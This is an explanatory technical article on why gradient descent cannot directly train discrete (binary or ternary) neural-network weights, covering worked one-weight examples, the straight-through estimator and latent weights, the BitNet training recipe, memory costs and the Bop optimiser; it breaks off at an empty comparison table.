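# Why gradient descent cannot train discrete parameters directly, and the methods used instead

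## Why gradient descent fails on discrete parameters

Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training machine-learning models, adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers) in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the model's error. Some models have parameters that cannot change in small steps because engineers restrict them to a few allowed values, such as −1 and +1, mostly to save memory and energy. On such parameters, gradient descent either makes no change or has no direction to follow. The problem arises even with a single parameter. The methods that get around it differ considerably in their assumptions and in what can be proved about them.

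### Weights, losses and gradient steps

A model is a formula that turns an input, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its parameters are mostly weights, which are numbers that the formula multiplies by the values passing through it. A neural network arranges its weights in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function called the activation to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. Weights can normally take finely spaced values. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) gives 0.00142 and −3.7891 as examples, in a format that uses 32 bits per number. In that format, a model with two billion weights takes up 8 GB.

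Training is the search for good weights. The loss is the number that training should make small, and it measures how badly the model fits its data. For each weight one can ask how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly while the others stayed put. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. A gradient step moves every weight a short way against its slope:

w ← w − η · g

Here g is the slope for the weight w, and the learning rate η controls the step size. Large networks compute their gradients by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works back through the layers, multiplying slopes by the chain rule. One backward pass gives the slope for every weight. Each step usually uses only a random sample of the data, which makes the gradient noisier but faster to compute.

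A slope gives a reliable estimate of the effect of a small change in a weight, but the estimate can be badly wrong for a large change, so training takes many small steps.

Suppose a model has one weight w, which can be any real number, and the loss ½(w − 0.3)², whose slope at w is w − 0.3. If w starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, the first step moves w to 1 − 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.993 and the second to about 0.986. Each step removes one hundredth of the remaining distance to the minimum at 0.3, so after 500 steps w is about 0.305.

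If the parameter can only be −1 or +1, the loss is 0.845 at −1 and 0.245 at +1. Comparing the two losses shows that +1 is the right answer, but gradient descent cannot be relied on to find it.

### A slope but no room to move

The loss formula is still defined at every real number, so it has a slope at both allowed values, −1 and +1. At w = +1 the slope is 0.7, and a gradient step moves the weight to 0.993, which is not allowed. Rounding to the nearest allowed value, which here means taking the sign, returns the weight to +1. The slope there is still 0.7, so every later step repeats this one.

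Rounding after each step does no harm at +1, which is the better setting. At −1, the slope of −1.3 correctly points towards +1, but the step only reaches −0.987, which rounds back to −1. A run that starts at −1 therefore stays there forever, with more than three times the achievable loss. Seventy-seven such steps added together would carry the weight past zero, but rounding erases each one before the next is added.

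A larger learning rate does not reliably solve the problem. In this example, any rate between about 0.77 and 1.43 happens to work, because it is high enough to move the weight from −1 across zero but too low to move it back from +1. Above 1.43, the weight flips at every step. The working range is not known in advance, and with many weights of different slopes, there may be no rate that works for all of them. A more basic problem is that the weight can only jump a distance of 2, which is too far for the slope to predict the change in loss. Based on the slope of 0.7 at w = +1, a move of 2 to the left should cut the loss by 1.4, but the actual move to −1 raises it by 0.6.

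Li, De and colleagues (2017), in *Training Quantized Nets*, write this naive scheme as w ← Q(w − η · g), where the quantiser Q turns a real number into an allowed value. They point out that the weights may never leave their starting values when the updates are much smaller than the spacing of the allowed values. Li and Hao (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Deep Learning*, also point out that a small gradient update to a discrete weight almost always lands outside the allowed set.

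How much this matters depends on the size of a typical step relative to the gap between allowed values, and even on fine grids the step is much smaller than the gap. *Draw Once* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that in the late, reinforcement-learning stage of language-model training, at a learning rate of one millionth, a typical step covers about a hundredth of the gap between neighbouring numbers in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. A weight that starts on a grid value must travel half a gap before it rounds to a different one, so it needs about fifty steps in the same direction. Earlier measurements cited in the paper found that about 99 per cent of the rounded weights did not change after a step. Training still works in these systems because the trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight, in which the small steps add up. *ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) gives vanishing updates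 as the main reason why most low-precision training keeps such a copy, and names the large language models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 as examples. A grid with only the values −1 and +1 is far coarser than any of these formats.

Smaller steps make the stall worse. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) proves, for least-squares regression, that once the weights are close enough to their best values, rounding to nearest cancels every weight's update in the same step, so training stops short of the optimum. The region where this happens grows as the learning rate shrinks, which is a problem because training runs usually finish by lowering the learning rate.

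In *Direct Quantized Training of Language Models with Stochastic Rounding*, Zhao, Tabaru and colleagues (2024) show the stall in a real network. They trained a language model of 130 million parameters with ternary weights (−1, 0 or +1) and kept no high-precision copy of the weights. Training failed to converge when they used deterministic rounding after each update. It converged with the same number of bits when they rounded up or down at random, with the odds set by the distance to each neighbouring value, so ternary weights alone did not cause the failure. Few weights change at each step even when training succeeds. In their reproduction of BitNet, a ternary model that does keep a high-precision copy, at most about 0.05 per cent of the ternary weights changed in a single step.

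### Room to move but no slope

One way to keep a discrete weight w at an allowed value is to compute it from a real number v, for example as w = sign(v). Gradient descent can then change v by any amount.

The loss, however, is now a step function of v, equal to 0.845 for every negative v and 0.245 for every positive v. Its slope is zero everywhere except at v = 0, where the loss jumps and the slope does not exist. The chain rule gives the same result. The slope with respect to v is the slope with respect to w times the slope of the sign function. At any positive v, this product is 0.7 × 0 = 0. The update is then v ← v − η · 0, so v does not move at any learning rate η.

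A finer grid adds more steps, but the loss is still flat on each one. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) uses a nearly identical example, with a target of 0.7 and a weight that rounds to a whole number. Every value from 0.5 up to 1.5 rounds to 1, so all of them give the same loss. The derivative of such a function is zero "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except at isolated points. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) works through a step function inside a larger program and also gets a zero derivative.

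In *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training*, Fang and Wang (2026) observed this effect in a 20-layer image classifier. They simulated analogue chips whose read-out circuits round each layer's outputs rather than its weights, but the chain rule applies in the same way to both. The gradient from the classification task vanished and training failed. A penalty on large weights, unrelated to the images, kept the total gradient above zero, so monitoring only its size could hide the failure. Training recovered when they treated the rounding function as if its slope were 1, a rule known as the straight-through estimator.

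*Latent Weights Do Not Exist* (Helwegen et al., 2019) describes both difficulties for binary networks. Even if the gradient with respect to a binary weight w is known, it is unclear how to use it to update a weight that has only two values. If w is instead defined as the sign of a real number v, then v can change in small steps, but the gradient with respect to v is zero almost everywhere. The most common methods compute the gradient with respect to w and apply it to v, and much of the theory is about whether this mismatch does damage.

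### Where discrete variables occur

Low-bit weights are the main case of discrete parameters. A ternary weight needs log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits instead of 16 or 32, which would shrink the 8 GB model to about 0.4 GB. Multiplying by −1, 0 or +1 also reduces to subtracting, skipping or adding. Ternary models have moved well beyond small demonstrations. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) measured 29 ternary language models and found that zeros made up as much as 51.5 per cent of the weights.

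Activations can be discrete too. A hard-threshold unit outputs +1 if its weighted sum is positive and −1 otherwise. *Deep Learning as a Mixed Convex-Combinatorial Optimization Problem* (Friesen and Domingos, 2017) notes that the first neural networks, single-layer perceptrons, used these units, and that researchers struggled to add more layers because backpropagation cannot pass a gradient through a unit with zero slope. Researchers switched to smooth activations and later returned to hard thresholds to save time and energy.

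Other networks must choose one of k categories, such as an entry from a fixed codebook when compressing an image, or a type of gate when assembling a logic circuit. The chain rule gives no useful gradient for this choice (Shah, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator*). If the network takes the category with the highest score, the slope is zero almost everywhere, and if it draws a category at random, the slope is undefined.

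Methods developed for one of these cases are also used in others, but discrete weights pose an additional problem. A network recomputes its activations and choices for every input, whereas a weight must persist from one training step to the next. Discrete weights therefore not only lack a useful gradient, but can also lose small updates when they are rounded back to their allowed values.

### Trying every setting, or rounding once

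With one binary weight, it is sensible to try both values, but N binary weights have 2^N settings. Ten weights have 1,024 settings, twenty have about a million, and a hundred have about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which a computer testing a billion settings a second would need some 40 trillion years to try. For two billion weights, the number of settings has about 600 million digits. Choices among categories have the same problem, since n choices among k options give kⁿ combinations, as Shah and colleagues note. Friesen and Domingos show that an exhaustive search over the outputs of threshold units finds the lowest loss whenever some setting of those outputs fits the data, but the search time grows exponentially with the number of units.

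The other shortcut is to train with real-valued weights and round the result once at the end. This works in the one-weight example, where the real-valued minimum is at 0.3, which rounds to +1. For a loss of this shape, the nearest allowed value is always best with a single weight, but it may not be with two weights, because their rounding errors interact.

Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, give a small case. Close to a minimum the slopes are nearly zero, so the damage from rounding depends on the curvature of the loss. If rounding changes the two weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂, then in their example the loss rises in proportion to

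Δ₁² + Δ₂² + Δ₁Δ₂

Suppose real-valued training ended at (0.2, 0.2) and the allowed values are −1 and +1. The four possible roundings cost:

| Rounded weights | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Rise in loss (proportional to) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1), the nearest | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.92 |
| (+1, −1) | 0.8 | −1.2 | 1.12 |
| (−1, +1) | −1.2 | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| (−1, −1) | −1.2 | −1.2 | 4.32 |

Rounding each weight to its nearest value increases the loss by 1.92, but rounding one of them in the other direction increases it by only 1.12, because of the product term. In a network layer, this term arises when two weights multiply inputs that tend to be large together, so rounding errors of the same sign add up in the layer's output, while errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

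The effect is large in real networks. Nagel and colleagues rounded the weights in only the first layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, to 4 bits and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Rounding each weight to the nearest value gave 52.29 per cent. Of 100 random choices of rounding up or down, 48 gave higher accuracy than nearest rounding, and the best reached 63.06 per cent. Rounding every weight up, or every weight down, gave 0.10 per cent, no better than guessing among a thousand classes.

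Finding the best rounding is then a search problem. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) shows that for one layer it amounts to finding the point of a tilted lattice closest to a given target, a classical problem for which no fast exact solution is known. The widely used GPTQ method finds a good approximation by rounding one weight at a time and adjusting the remaining ones to compensate, and it keeps language models close to their original accuracy at 4 bits. But its calculation assumes that the rounding errors are small, which they are not when each weight must be −1 or +1. Nikdan and colleagues note that rounding after training typically loses more accuracy than training with the rounding in place, especially at very low precision.

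### Five views of what to do

Researchers have answered the obstacle in five main ways:

- Keep a continuous number behind each discrete weight, take the slope at the discrete weight and add the step to the continuous number (the latent weight), on the view that the discrete weight is a rounded version of a real one.
- Keep the same continuous number but regard it as a memory of past slopes that serves only to decide when the discrete weight flips, as Helwegen and colleagues argue.
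- Treat each discrete weight as a random draw and train the probabilities behind the draw, which can change by small amounts.
- Let the weights take intermediate values at first and tighten the constraint until only allowed values remain, as Nagel and colleagues do when they choose between rounding up and rounding down.
- Give up gradient steps on the weights and choose among the allowed values directly, as Li and Hao do with a method from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time.

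## Keeping a continuous copy of each discrete weight

The standard method keeps a real-valued copy of each discrete weight, called the latent weight. It computes the gradient at the discrete weight but applies the update to the latent weight, where small steps can add up.

### The algorithm

Write v for a latent weight, w for the discrete weight computed from it, and Q for the quantiser that turns v into w. Training repeats the first five steps below for all the weights at once:

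1. Quantise each latent weight: w = Q(v).
2. Run the model forward on a sample of the data, using only the discrete weights, and compute the loss L.
3. Run backpropagation, again with the discrete weights, to get the slope g = ∂L/∂w for each of them.
4. Apply the step to the latent weight: v ← v − η · g.
5. If v has left the range from −1 to +1, clip it back to the nearer end.
6. When training ends, quantise one last time, keep the discrete weights and discard the latent ones.

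As a single formula, the update is

v ← clip(v − η · ∂L/∂w, −1, +1), with ∂L/∂w measured at w = Q(v)

The chain rule breaks between steps 3 and 4. The correct slope for v would be

∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂w · Q′(v)

and Q′(v), the slope of the quantiser, is zero almost everywhere. The algorithm puts 1 in its place. This substitution is the straight-through estimator, or STE: the forward pass uses the real quantiser, while the backward pass treats it as the identity function, whose output equals its input. The number g is a perfectly good slope, but it is the slope for w, and the algorithm uses it to move v. Any direction that stands in for a missing gradient in this way is a substitute gradient.

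In the one-weight example, with the loss ½(w − 0.3)², let the latent weight start at −0.3 and the learning rate be 0.01. Its sign is negative, so w = −1, where the slope is −1.3. Each step therefore raises the latent weight by 0.013:

| Step | Latent weight before | Discrete weight used | Slope | Latent weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.300 | −1 | −1.3 | −0.287 |
| 2 | −0.287 | −1 | −1.3 | −0.274 |
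| 23 | −0.014 | −1 | −1.3 | −0.001 |
| 24 | −0.001 | −1 | −1.3 | +0.012 |

The loss stays at 0.845 for 23 steps. On the 24th step the latent weight crosses zero, the discrete weight flips to +1, and the loss drops to 0.245. At +1 the slope is positive and pushes the latent weight back down, so this drop does not show whether such updates reduce the loss in general.

Clipping limits how far a latent weight can drift while its sign stays the same, and so how many steps it needs to cross back over zero. In the example, a latent weight of −1 would need 77 steps to cross zero and one of −5 would need 385, although both give the same discrete weight.

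### Why the steps go to a high-precision number

In *BinaryConnect*, Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015) trained image classifiers with binary weights and argued for keeping a continuous copy of each weight. Gradient descent makes a very large number of tiny, noisy changes. Even if only the sign of each weight matters at the end, they argued, finding the right sign requires adding up these changes in a continuous quantity and then taking its sign.

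Adding up many noisy slopes can give a much more reliable direction than using one. Suppose, for illustration, that the true slope is −1.3 and each sample adds random noise with a standard deviation of 13. A single measured slope then has the right sign only about 54 per cent of the time, so setting the weight from the latest slope would be little better than chance. The sum of 400 such slopes has the right sign about 98 per cent of the time. To form that sum, training needs a number precise enough to register each slope. Courbariaux and colleagues cite earlier work that put the minimum for ordinary gradient descent at 6 to 8 bits per weight.

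The other half of their argument is that the weights used to compute the loss can be much less precise than the number that accumulates the steps. Rounding a weight to −1 or +1 adds noise, but networks tolerate a lot of noise in their weights. The training method DropConnect replaces a random half of the weights with zeros at each pass, and the resulting networks often do better on new data. On this view, only the average value of a weight needs high precision.

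Courbariaux and colleagues tried two quantisers. The deterministic one takes the sign of v, counting zero as positive. The stochastic one draws +1 at random with probability

p = clip((v + 1)/2, 0, 1)

and −1 otherwise. At v = −0.3, p is 0.35, so the average of many draws is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.3, the latent weight itself.

Their argument fits the stochastic quantiser better. They write the final weight as the sign of a sum of slopes at the latent weights, but their algorithm uses slopes at the binary weights. In the one-weight example, the slope at v = −0.3 is −0.6, but the deterministic scheme uses −1.3. The stochastic scheme uses −1.3 with probability 0.65 and +0.7 with probability 0.35, which averages to exactly −0.6. The match is exact because the slope of this loss changes linearly with the weight. For other losses it is only approximate. The deterministic quantiser does not average over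 draws, and the hope is that rounding errors on the many weights feeding each unit roughly cancel.

After training, Courbariaux and colleagues ran the deterministic version with its binary weights, so only that version gave them a discrete model. They ran the stochastic version with its real-valued latent weights, treating the binary draws as noise to remove once training was over.

After deterministic training, the latent weights may not work as a model at all. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a language model converted to ternary weights by the two-level scheme, with a switch that makes it run on its latent weights instead. With the switch on, the model produced gibberish. The test was meant to confirm that the model really ran on its ternary weights, but the result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the latent weights are the true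 model and the discrete ones a rough copy. Training had measured the loss only at the discrete weights, so nothing kept the latent weights working as a model.

Courbariaux and colleagues also chose the scheme for a hardware reason. Training a network involves three large sets of multiplications: one in the forward pass, one to carry slopes back through the layers, and one to compute the slope for each weight. Binary weights turn the first two sets into additions and subtractions, which removes about two thirds of the multiplications on a chip designed for such weights.

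### Where the straight-through rule came from

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named this rule the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, a paper on discrete activations. They wanted a network to save computation by switching off most of its units for any given input. The switches were units that output 1 or 0 at random, with a probability set by their input. The rule, one of the methods they compared for training these units, uses the slope for a unit's output as the slope for its input.

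Bengio and colleagues called the STE "clearly a biased estimator", meaning that even its average over many random draws is not the true slope. They noted that it has the right sign with a single layer of switches, but that nothing guarantees this once the slope has passed through more layers. They tested it in a classifier of handwritten digits with 2,000 switches, each on about a tenth of the time. It still gave the lowest test error of the seven designs compared, 1.39 per cent, against 1.89 per cent for an estimator that is correct on average. They described the result as surprising. This was one small experiment, but the STE has continued to give good results despite its weak theory.

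Bengio and colleagues credited the idea to lecture 15b of Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 online course. The slides for that lecture in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, do not contain the rule. They cover autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Lecture 15d mentions that Alex Krizhevsky found it easier to train the compressed code with random binary units, but does not explain how the slopes get through them. In the transcript of an earlier lecture, *Using noise as a regularizer*, Hinton proposes something closer to the rule. He suggests making the units binary and random on the forward pass, then doing the backward pass as if they had output their ordinary real values. Taken literally, this keeps the slope of the smooth function that sets the probability. Bengio and colleagues also tried that variant and got better results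 when they left the slope out.

Keeping a high-precision copy of discrete weights predates *BinaryConnect*. Courbariaux and colleagues describe two earlier projects that trained a network in high precision, reduced its weights to −H, 0 and +H, with H chosen to minimise the output error, and then retrained it. The retraining used the ternary weights in the forward and backward passes and applied updates to the high-precision weights. *BinaryConnect* differed by using binary weights from the start of training, without a pretrained real-valued network.

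### Changes to the quantiser

Later methods keep the algorithm and mostly change the quantiser or the slope that stands in for it.

A plain sign function gives every weight the same size, 1, which may be far from the size that suits a layer. *BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a binary language model, therefore multiplies the signs by a scale factor β, the average absolute value of the latent weights in the matrix. For example, the latent weights 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.5 have an average absolute value of 0.3, so the quantised weights are 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3. The squared rounding errors add up to 0.10, against 2.06 with plain signs, and no other single scale gives a smaller total. *BitNet* also subtracts the average latent weight before taking signs, so that neither sign dominates. The scale adds only one stored number per matrix. When several processors share a matrix, each can compute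 a scale for its own group of weights, so they don't have to exchange data to agree on a common one.

A ternary quantiser sets a weight to zero when its magnitude falls below a threshold. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, divide each latent weight by the average absolute value and round to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1, which puts the threshold at half that average. Nargund and Shukla (2026), in *TernaryLM*, use half the standard deviation of the layer's latent weights. If the latent weights followed a bell curve, the first rule would set about 31 per cent of them to zero and the second about 38 per cent. Trained weights cluster more tightly around zero than a bell curve does. Nargund and Shukla found that 60 to 62 per cent of weights were zero in the middle layers of their model, and roughly 45 to 55 per cent in the first and last layers.

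Finer grids use the same formula with more levels:

Q(v) = s · clip(round(v/s), −n, n)

The step size s is the gap between neighbouring levels, and n is the number of levels on each side of zero. Ternary weights are the case n = 1, and n = 7 gives fifteen levels, which fit in 4 bits. Training can also adjust s by gradient descent. If the backward pass treats rounding as the identity, the slope of Q with respect to s is round(v/s) − v/s inside the range and ±n beyond it. For v = 0.7 and s = 1, the weight rounds up to 1 and the slope is 0.3, so a slightly smaller step size would bring the quantised weight closer to the latent one. For weights beyond the range, a larger step size would do so. Nargund and Shukla use a simpler form of this idea, in which each layer multiplies its ternary values by one learned scale.

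Another variant sets the substitute slope to 1 while v lies between −1 and +1, and to 0 outside that range. Without clipping, a latent weight that strays outside the range gets a slope of zero and may never return, whereas a clipped one stays at the edge and moves back as soon as its slope changes sign. Threshold activations need no latent copy, but the same substitute slope can replace that of their step function. The problem is milder there because each new input gives the unit a new value.

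Training can also start from a finished full-precision model, whose weights become the first latent weights. The conversion in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* uses

w = v + λ · (Q(v) − v)

where λ = 0 gives the original weights, λ = 1 the ternary ones, and values in between a blend. The backward pass treats the whole second term as a constant, so the slope of w with respect to v is 1 at every λ. The blend softens the change in the forward pass and leaves the straight-through rule as it was.

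Discrete weights have uses besides saving memory. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains small networks with weights of −1, 0 and +1 because a suitable network of that kind can be read as a formula in a many-valued logic. In ten trials on each of six data sets, the STE always produced whole-number weights, as it must, because its forward pass uses no others. A second-order method trained real-valued weights instead, and these sometimes failed to settle near whole numbers as intended.

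### A ternary language model, line by line

BitNet b1.58 2B4T is a language model with two billion parameters that Microsoft Research released in 2025. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, describe how they trained it from scratch on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model is a Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, in which they replaced the ordinary matrix multiplications with a layer called BitLinear. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet*, the journal version of the earlier work, print the code for this layer. During training it does the following:

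1. Normalise the incoming activations x, dividing them by their typical size.
2. Round the activations to 8 bits: for each token, scale them so that the largest has size 127, round to whole numbers, and scale back.
3. Compute β, the average absolute value of the latent weights v in the matrix.
4. Quantise the weights: Q(v) = β · clip(round(v/β), −1, 1).
5. Set w = v + detach(Q(v) − v), and treat the activations in the same way.
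6. Multiply the activations by w and pass on the result.

Suppose the matrix has four latent weights, 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7. Then β is 0.5, and dividing the weights by it gives 1.8, −0.2, 0.6 and −1.4. Rounding and clipping turn these into 1, 0, 1 and −1, so the layer computes with 0.5, 0, 0.5 and −0.5.

The fifth line contains the straight-through estimator. The command "detach" makes the software treat the expression in brackets as a constant when it computes slopes. In the forward pass, the two copies of v cancel and leave Q(v). In the backward pass, only the first v counts, and its slope is 1. Programmers can therefore add the estimator to an existing training program without changing the backpropagation code.

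The line also discards a small true gradient. β depends on every latent weight in the matrix, so a slight change in one of them changes the scale of all the quantised weights. This changes the loss, which is therefore not completely flat in v with this quantiser. But the effect of any one latent weight on β is inversely proportional to the number of weights in the matrix, and it gives no information about whether that weight should be −1, 0 or +1.

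After the backward pass, the Adam optimiser updates the latent weights. Adam is a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent slopes. Its settings differ from those for a full-precision model in two ways, both because of the two levels.

Training a ternary model this way takes a much higher learning rate than training a full-precision model, because a small change in a latent weight usually leaves the ternary weight unchanged. This problem is worst early in training, when the model should be improving fastest. Wang and colleagues tried several remedies and found that raising the learning rate was the simplest and best. For a ternary model with three billion parameters, they started at a peak rate of 0.0012, six times the rate for the full-precision model they compared it with. They lowered the rate about halfway through training, and the loss fell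 sharply at that point.

Wang and colleagues also changed the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In an ordinary network, this discourages large weights. Here it shrinks all the latent weights in proportion, which leaves the ternary values unchanged because β shrinks too. But the next gradient step is then larger relative to the latent weights, so the ternary weights change more often. They therefore turned weight decay off for the second half of training to let the weights settle, and the loss then fell faster even at an unchanged learning rate. Ma and colleagues trained the 2025 model in the same two stages, with weight decay peaking at 0.1 in the first and set to zero in the second. They also saved their higher-quality data for the second stage.

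The developers pre-trained the model on general text, then fine-tuned it on instructions and on people's preferences between answers, as in other chat models. To run the trained model, they quantise the weights once and store them, drop the detach trick, and apply the scales after the matrix multiplication.

Other groups have adopted the recipe with small changes. *Falcon Edge* removed the normalisation inside the BitNet layers and reported no loss of performance. Nargund and Shukla trained a model of 132 million parameters on a single graphics processor, using their own threshold and learned scales. They kept the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, in full precision because quantising it had badly damaged the model's vocabulary in early trials. *Sherry* (2026), which packs ternary weights more tightly, also trains them with latent weights and the STE, then discards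 the latent weights after training.

### What the copy costs in memory

The finished model is small, but training it takes about as much memory as training an ordinary model. Adam stores two running averages for each latent weight, one of its slopes and one of their squares. If the latent weights and slopes take 16 bits each and the averages 32 bits each, a model with two billion weights needs roughly:

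| Stored item | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ternary weights, at the theoretical 1.585 bits | 0.2 | 0.4 GB |
| Ternary weights, packed into 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.5 GB |
| Latent weights | 2 | 4 GB |
| Slopes | 2 | 4 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 16 GB |

The latent weights and the averages take up 20 GB, about 40 to 50 times the size of the resulting ternary weights. Training also needs memory for the activations held for the backward pass. The ternary form saves nothing during training in the published BitNet code, which stores the quantised weights as ordinary floating-point numbers and leaves faster routines to later work.

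Even the finished model is often larger than the number of ternary weights suggests. *Sherry* notes that many systems pad each ternary weight to 2 bits to suit the hardware. The parts left in full precision can add even more to the size. Bhalani (2026), in *Ternary Vision Encoders Without the Straight-Through Estimator*, found that in one image model, three layers that standard recipes do not quantise held 5.6 per cent of the parameters but took up nearly half of the packed model. Leaving them unquantised limited the compression to 8.2 times, while quantising them too would have allowed 14.2 times. In the 2024 BitNet experiments, a ternary model with three billion parameters used 2.22 GB of memory when running, about 3.6 times less than the 7.89 GB used by its 16-bit counterpart.

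The training memory may not matter much to a company that trains a model once and runs it on millions of devices. It matters more to anyone who wants to train or adapt a model on a small device that has room for the discrete weights but not for the latent weights and Adam's averages. Methods that reduce this memory store the latent weights at lower precision or do without them, as Zhao and colleagues did with stochastic rounding.

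## Treating the continuous copy as a memory for flips

In a network with binary weights, the forward pass uses only the sign of each latent weight, so values of 0.01 and 0.9 both act as +1 and produce the same output. Helwegen and colleagues therefore argue that a latent weight is not really a weight. They split it into its sign, which is the binary weight, and its size, which they call inertia. The larger the size, the more opposing gradient it takes to flip the weight. On this view, the size belongs to the optimiser, as momentum does, and training can change a binary weight only by flipping it.

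Helwegen and colleagues put the latent weights back into the trained network while keeping the activations binary. Accuracy was the same or lower on both training and validation data, even after they recomputed the network's normalisation statistics. The ternary language model that produced gibberish when it ran on its latent weights is a more extreme case. If the binary weights were a rounded approximation of the latent ones, which is the more common view, restoring the latent weights should have raised accuracy.

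The argument holds exactly only when the quantiser just takes the sign of each latent weight. BitNet also multiplies by a scale β, the average absolute value of the latent weights, so their magnitudes affect the output, but only through that average. With ternary weights, magnitude also determines whether a weight rounds to 0 or ±1, so the distance to the nearest rounding threshold acts as inertia.

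### Learning rates, clipping and weight decay

Suppose the initial latent weights and the learning rate are ten times larger. The signs are the same at the start, so the network computes the same slopes. Every update is then ten times larger, and so is every new latent weight, so the signs also match at the next step and all later ones. In the one-weight example, a start at −0.3 with a learning rate of 0.01 and a start at −3 with a rate of 0.1 both flip on step 24.

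Helwegen and colleagues prove this for any scaling factor, provided that nothing else in the algorithm depends on the size of the latent weights. Clipping breaks that condition, but they saw much the same effect in practice. With a standard initialisation, a learning rate of 1 worked much better than 0.01, and shrinking the initial weights to a hundredth of their size gave the same improvement. So the learning rate matters only relative to the size of the latent weights. Lowering it during training gives the accumulated inertia more influence and makes flips rarer, while clipping limits how much inertia can accumulate.

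Weight decay is harder to justify on the usual account, because a binary weight always has size 1. Quist, Li and van Gemert (2023), in *Understanding weight-magnitude hyperparameters in training binary networks*, found another role for it. With a decay factor λ, the latent update is

v ← (1 − ηλ) · v − η · g

If the latent weight v starts at zero, after many steps it equals −η times a sum of all past slopes, in which each slope has shrunk by a factor of 1 − ηλ for every step since. The η in front doesn't affect the sign of v, so the sign depends on η and λ only through their product. The latent weight is then a moving average of past slopes, with its sign reversed, that reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps. For a learning rate η of 0.1 and a decay λ of 0.0001, that is 100,000 steps. Momentum smooths the slopes a second time.

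Quist and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When they started the latent weights at zero, did not clip them and held the product ηλ fixed, all the learning rates they tried gave equal accuracy. *Equal Bits* (2021) had earlier measured the flips directly and found that more weight decay produced more of them, while a falling learning rate produced fewer. The BitNet recipe of switching weight decay off halfway through training also fits this account, because it lengthens the memory.

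### What the size of a latent weight measures

*Synaptic Metaplasticity in Binarized Neural Networks* (Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues, 2020) showed that the size of a latent weight also carries information about the loss. If the target in the one-weight example is 1.5 instead of 0.3, the loss is ½(w − 1.5)². At w = +1 the slope is −0.5, so without clipping the latent weight grows by 0.5 times the learning rate at every step. The paper proves that, for quadratic losses in which the weights do not interact, flipping a weight whose latent value keeps growing raises the loss by twice the curvature plus twice the growth per step divided by the learning rate. The curvature here is 1, so the increase is 2 + 1 = 3, which matches the rise in the loss from 0.125 to 3.125.

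The result covers only weights whose real-valued optimum lies beyond ±1. If the optimum is 0.3, the latent weight hovers around zero instead. Laborieux and colleagues also flipped weights in a network trained on handwritten digits, where the assumptions of the proof do not hold. In every layer, the loss rose more when the flipped weights had larger latent weights.

### Bop

If the latent weight is only there to decide when to flip, a simpler record of past slopes might do the same job. Helwegen and colleagues built such an optimiser and called it Bop, for Binary Optimizer. It keeps one number m per weight, a moving average of the slopes at the binary weights:

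m ← (1 − γ) · m + γ · g

The method flips the weight w when |m| exceeds a threshold τ and m has the same sign as w. The signs must match because a positive slope means the loss falls as the weight falls, and only a weight of +1 can fall. The rate γ sets how long a slope must persist to cause a flip, and τ sets how strong it must be.

The threshold is the new element. A flip moves a weight by 2. For a quadratic loss with slope g and curvature h, a downhill flip changes the loss by 2h − 2|g|, so it lowers the loss only if |g| is greater than h. In the one-weight example h is 1, so a flip lowers the loss from −1, where the slope is −1.3, but not from +1, where the slope is 0.7.

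Suppose Bop starts at w = −1 with m = 0, γ = 0.1 and τ = 1. The average m moves towards −1.3 and passes −1 on the 14th step, which flips the weight to +1. The slope is now 0.7, so m climbs towards 0.7 and never reaches the threshold of 1. The weight therefore stays at +1, the better setting. Any threshold between 0.7 and 1.3 gives this result. Below 0.7 the weight flips back and forth forever, and above 1.3 it stays at −1. When γ is 1, m is just the latest slope, and Bop is identical to rounding after every step with a learning rate of 1/τ. The threshold limits are therefore the reciprocals of 1.43 and 0.77, the limits on the learning rate in the naive scheme.

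Two-level training does not settle in this example. The latent weight rises by 0.013 per step while the binary weight w is −1 and falls by 0.007 per step while w is +1, so it ends up hovering around zero. As a result, w spends 65 per cent of its steps at +1 and 35 per cent at −1. Its average is 0.3, the real-valued optimum, but the model keeps switching between the two losses unless something else ends the flipping.

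In a real network each weight has its own curvature, so one threshold cannot suit all of them, and Helwegen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed value may not be the best choice. They set it by trial, at one hundred-millionth in their main experiments. On CIFAR-10, Bop reached 91.3 per cent accuracy against 90.9 for carefully tuned latent weights with Adam. On ImageNet they compared it with published results for three binary networks:

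| Network | Bop | Latent weights |
|---|---|---|
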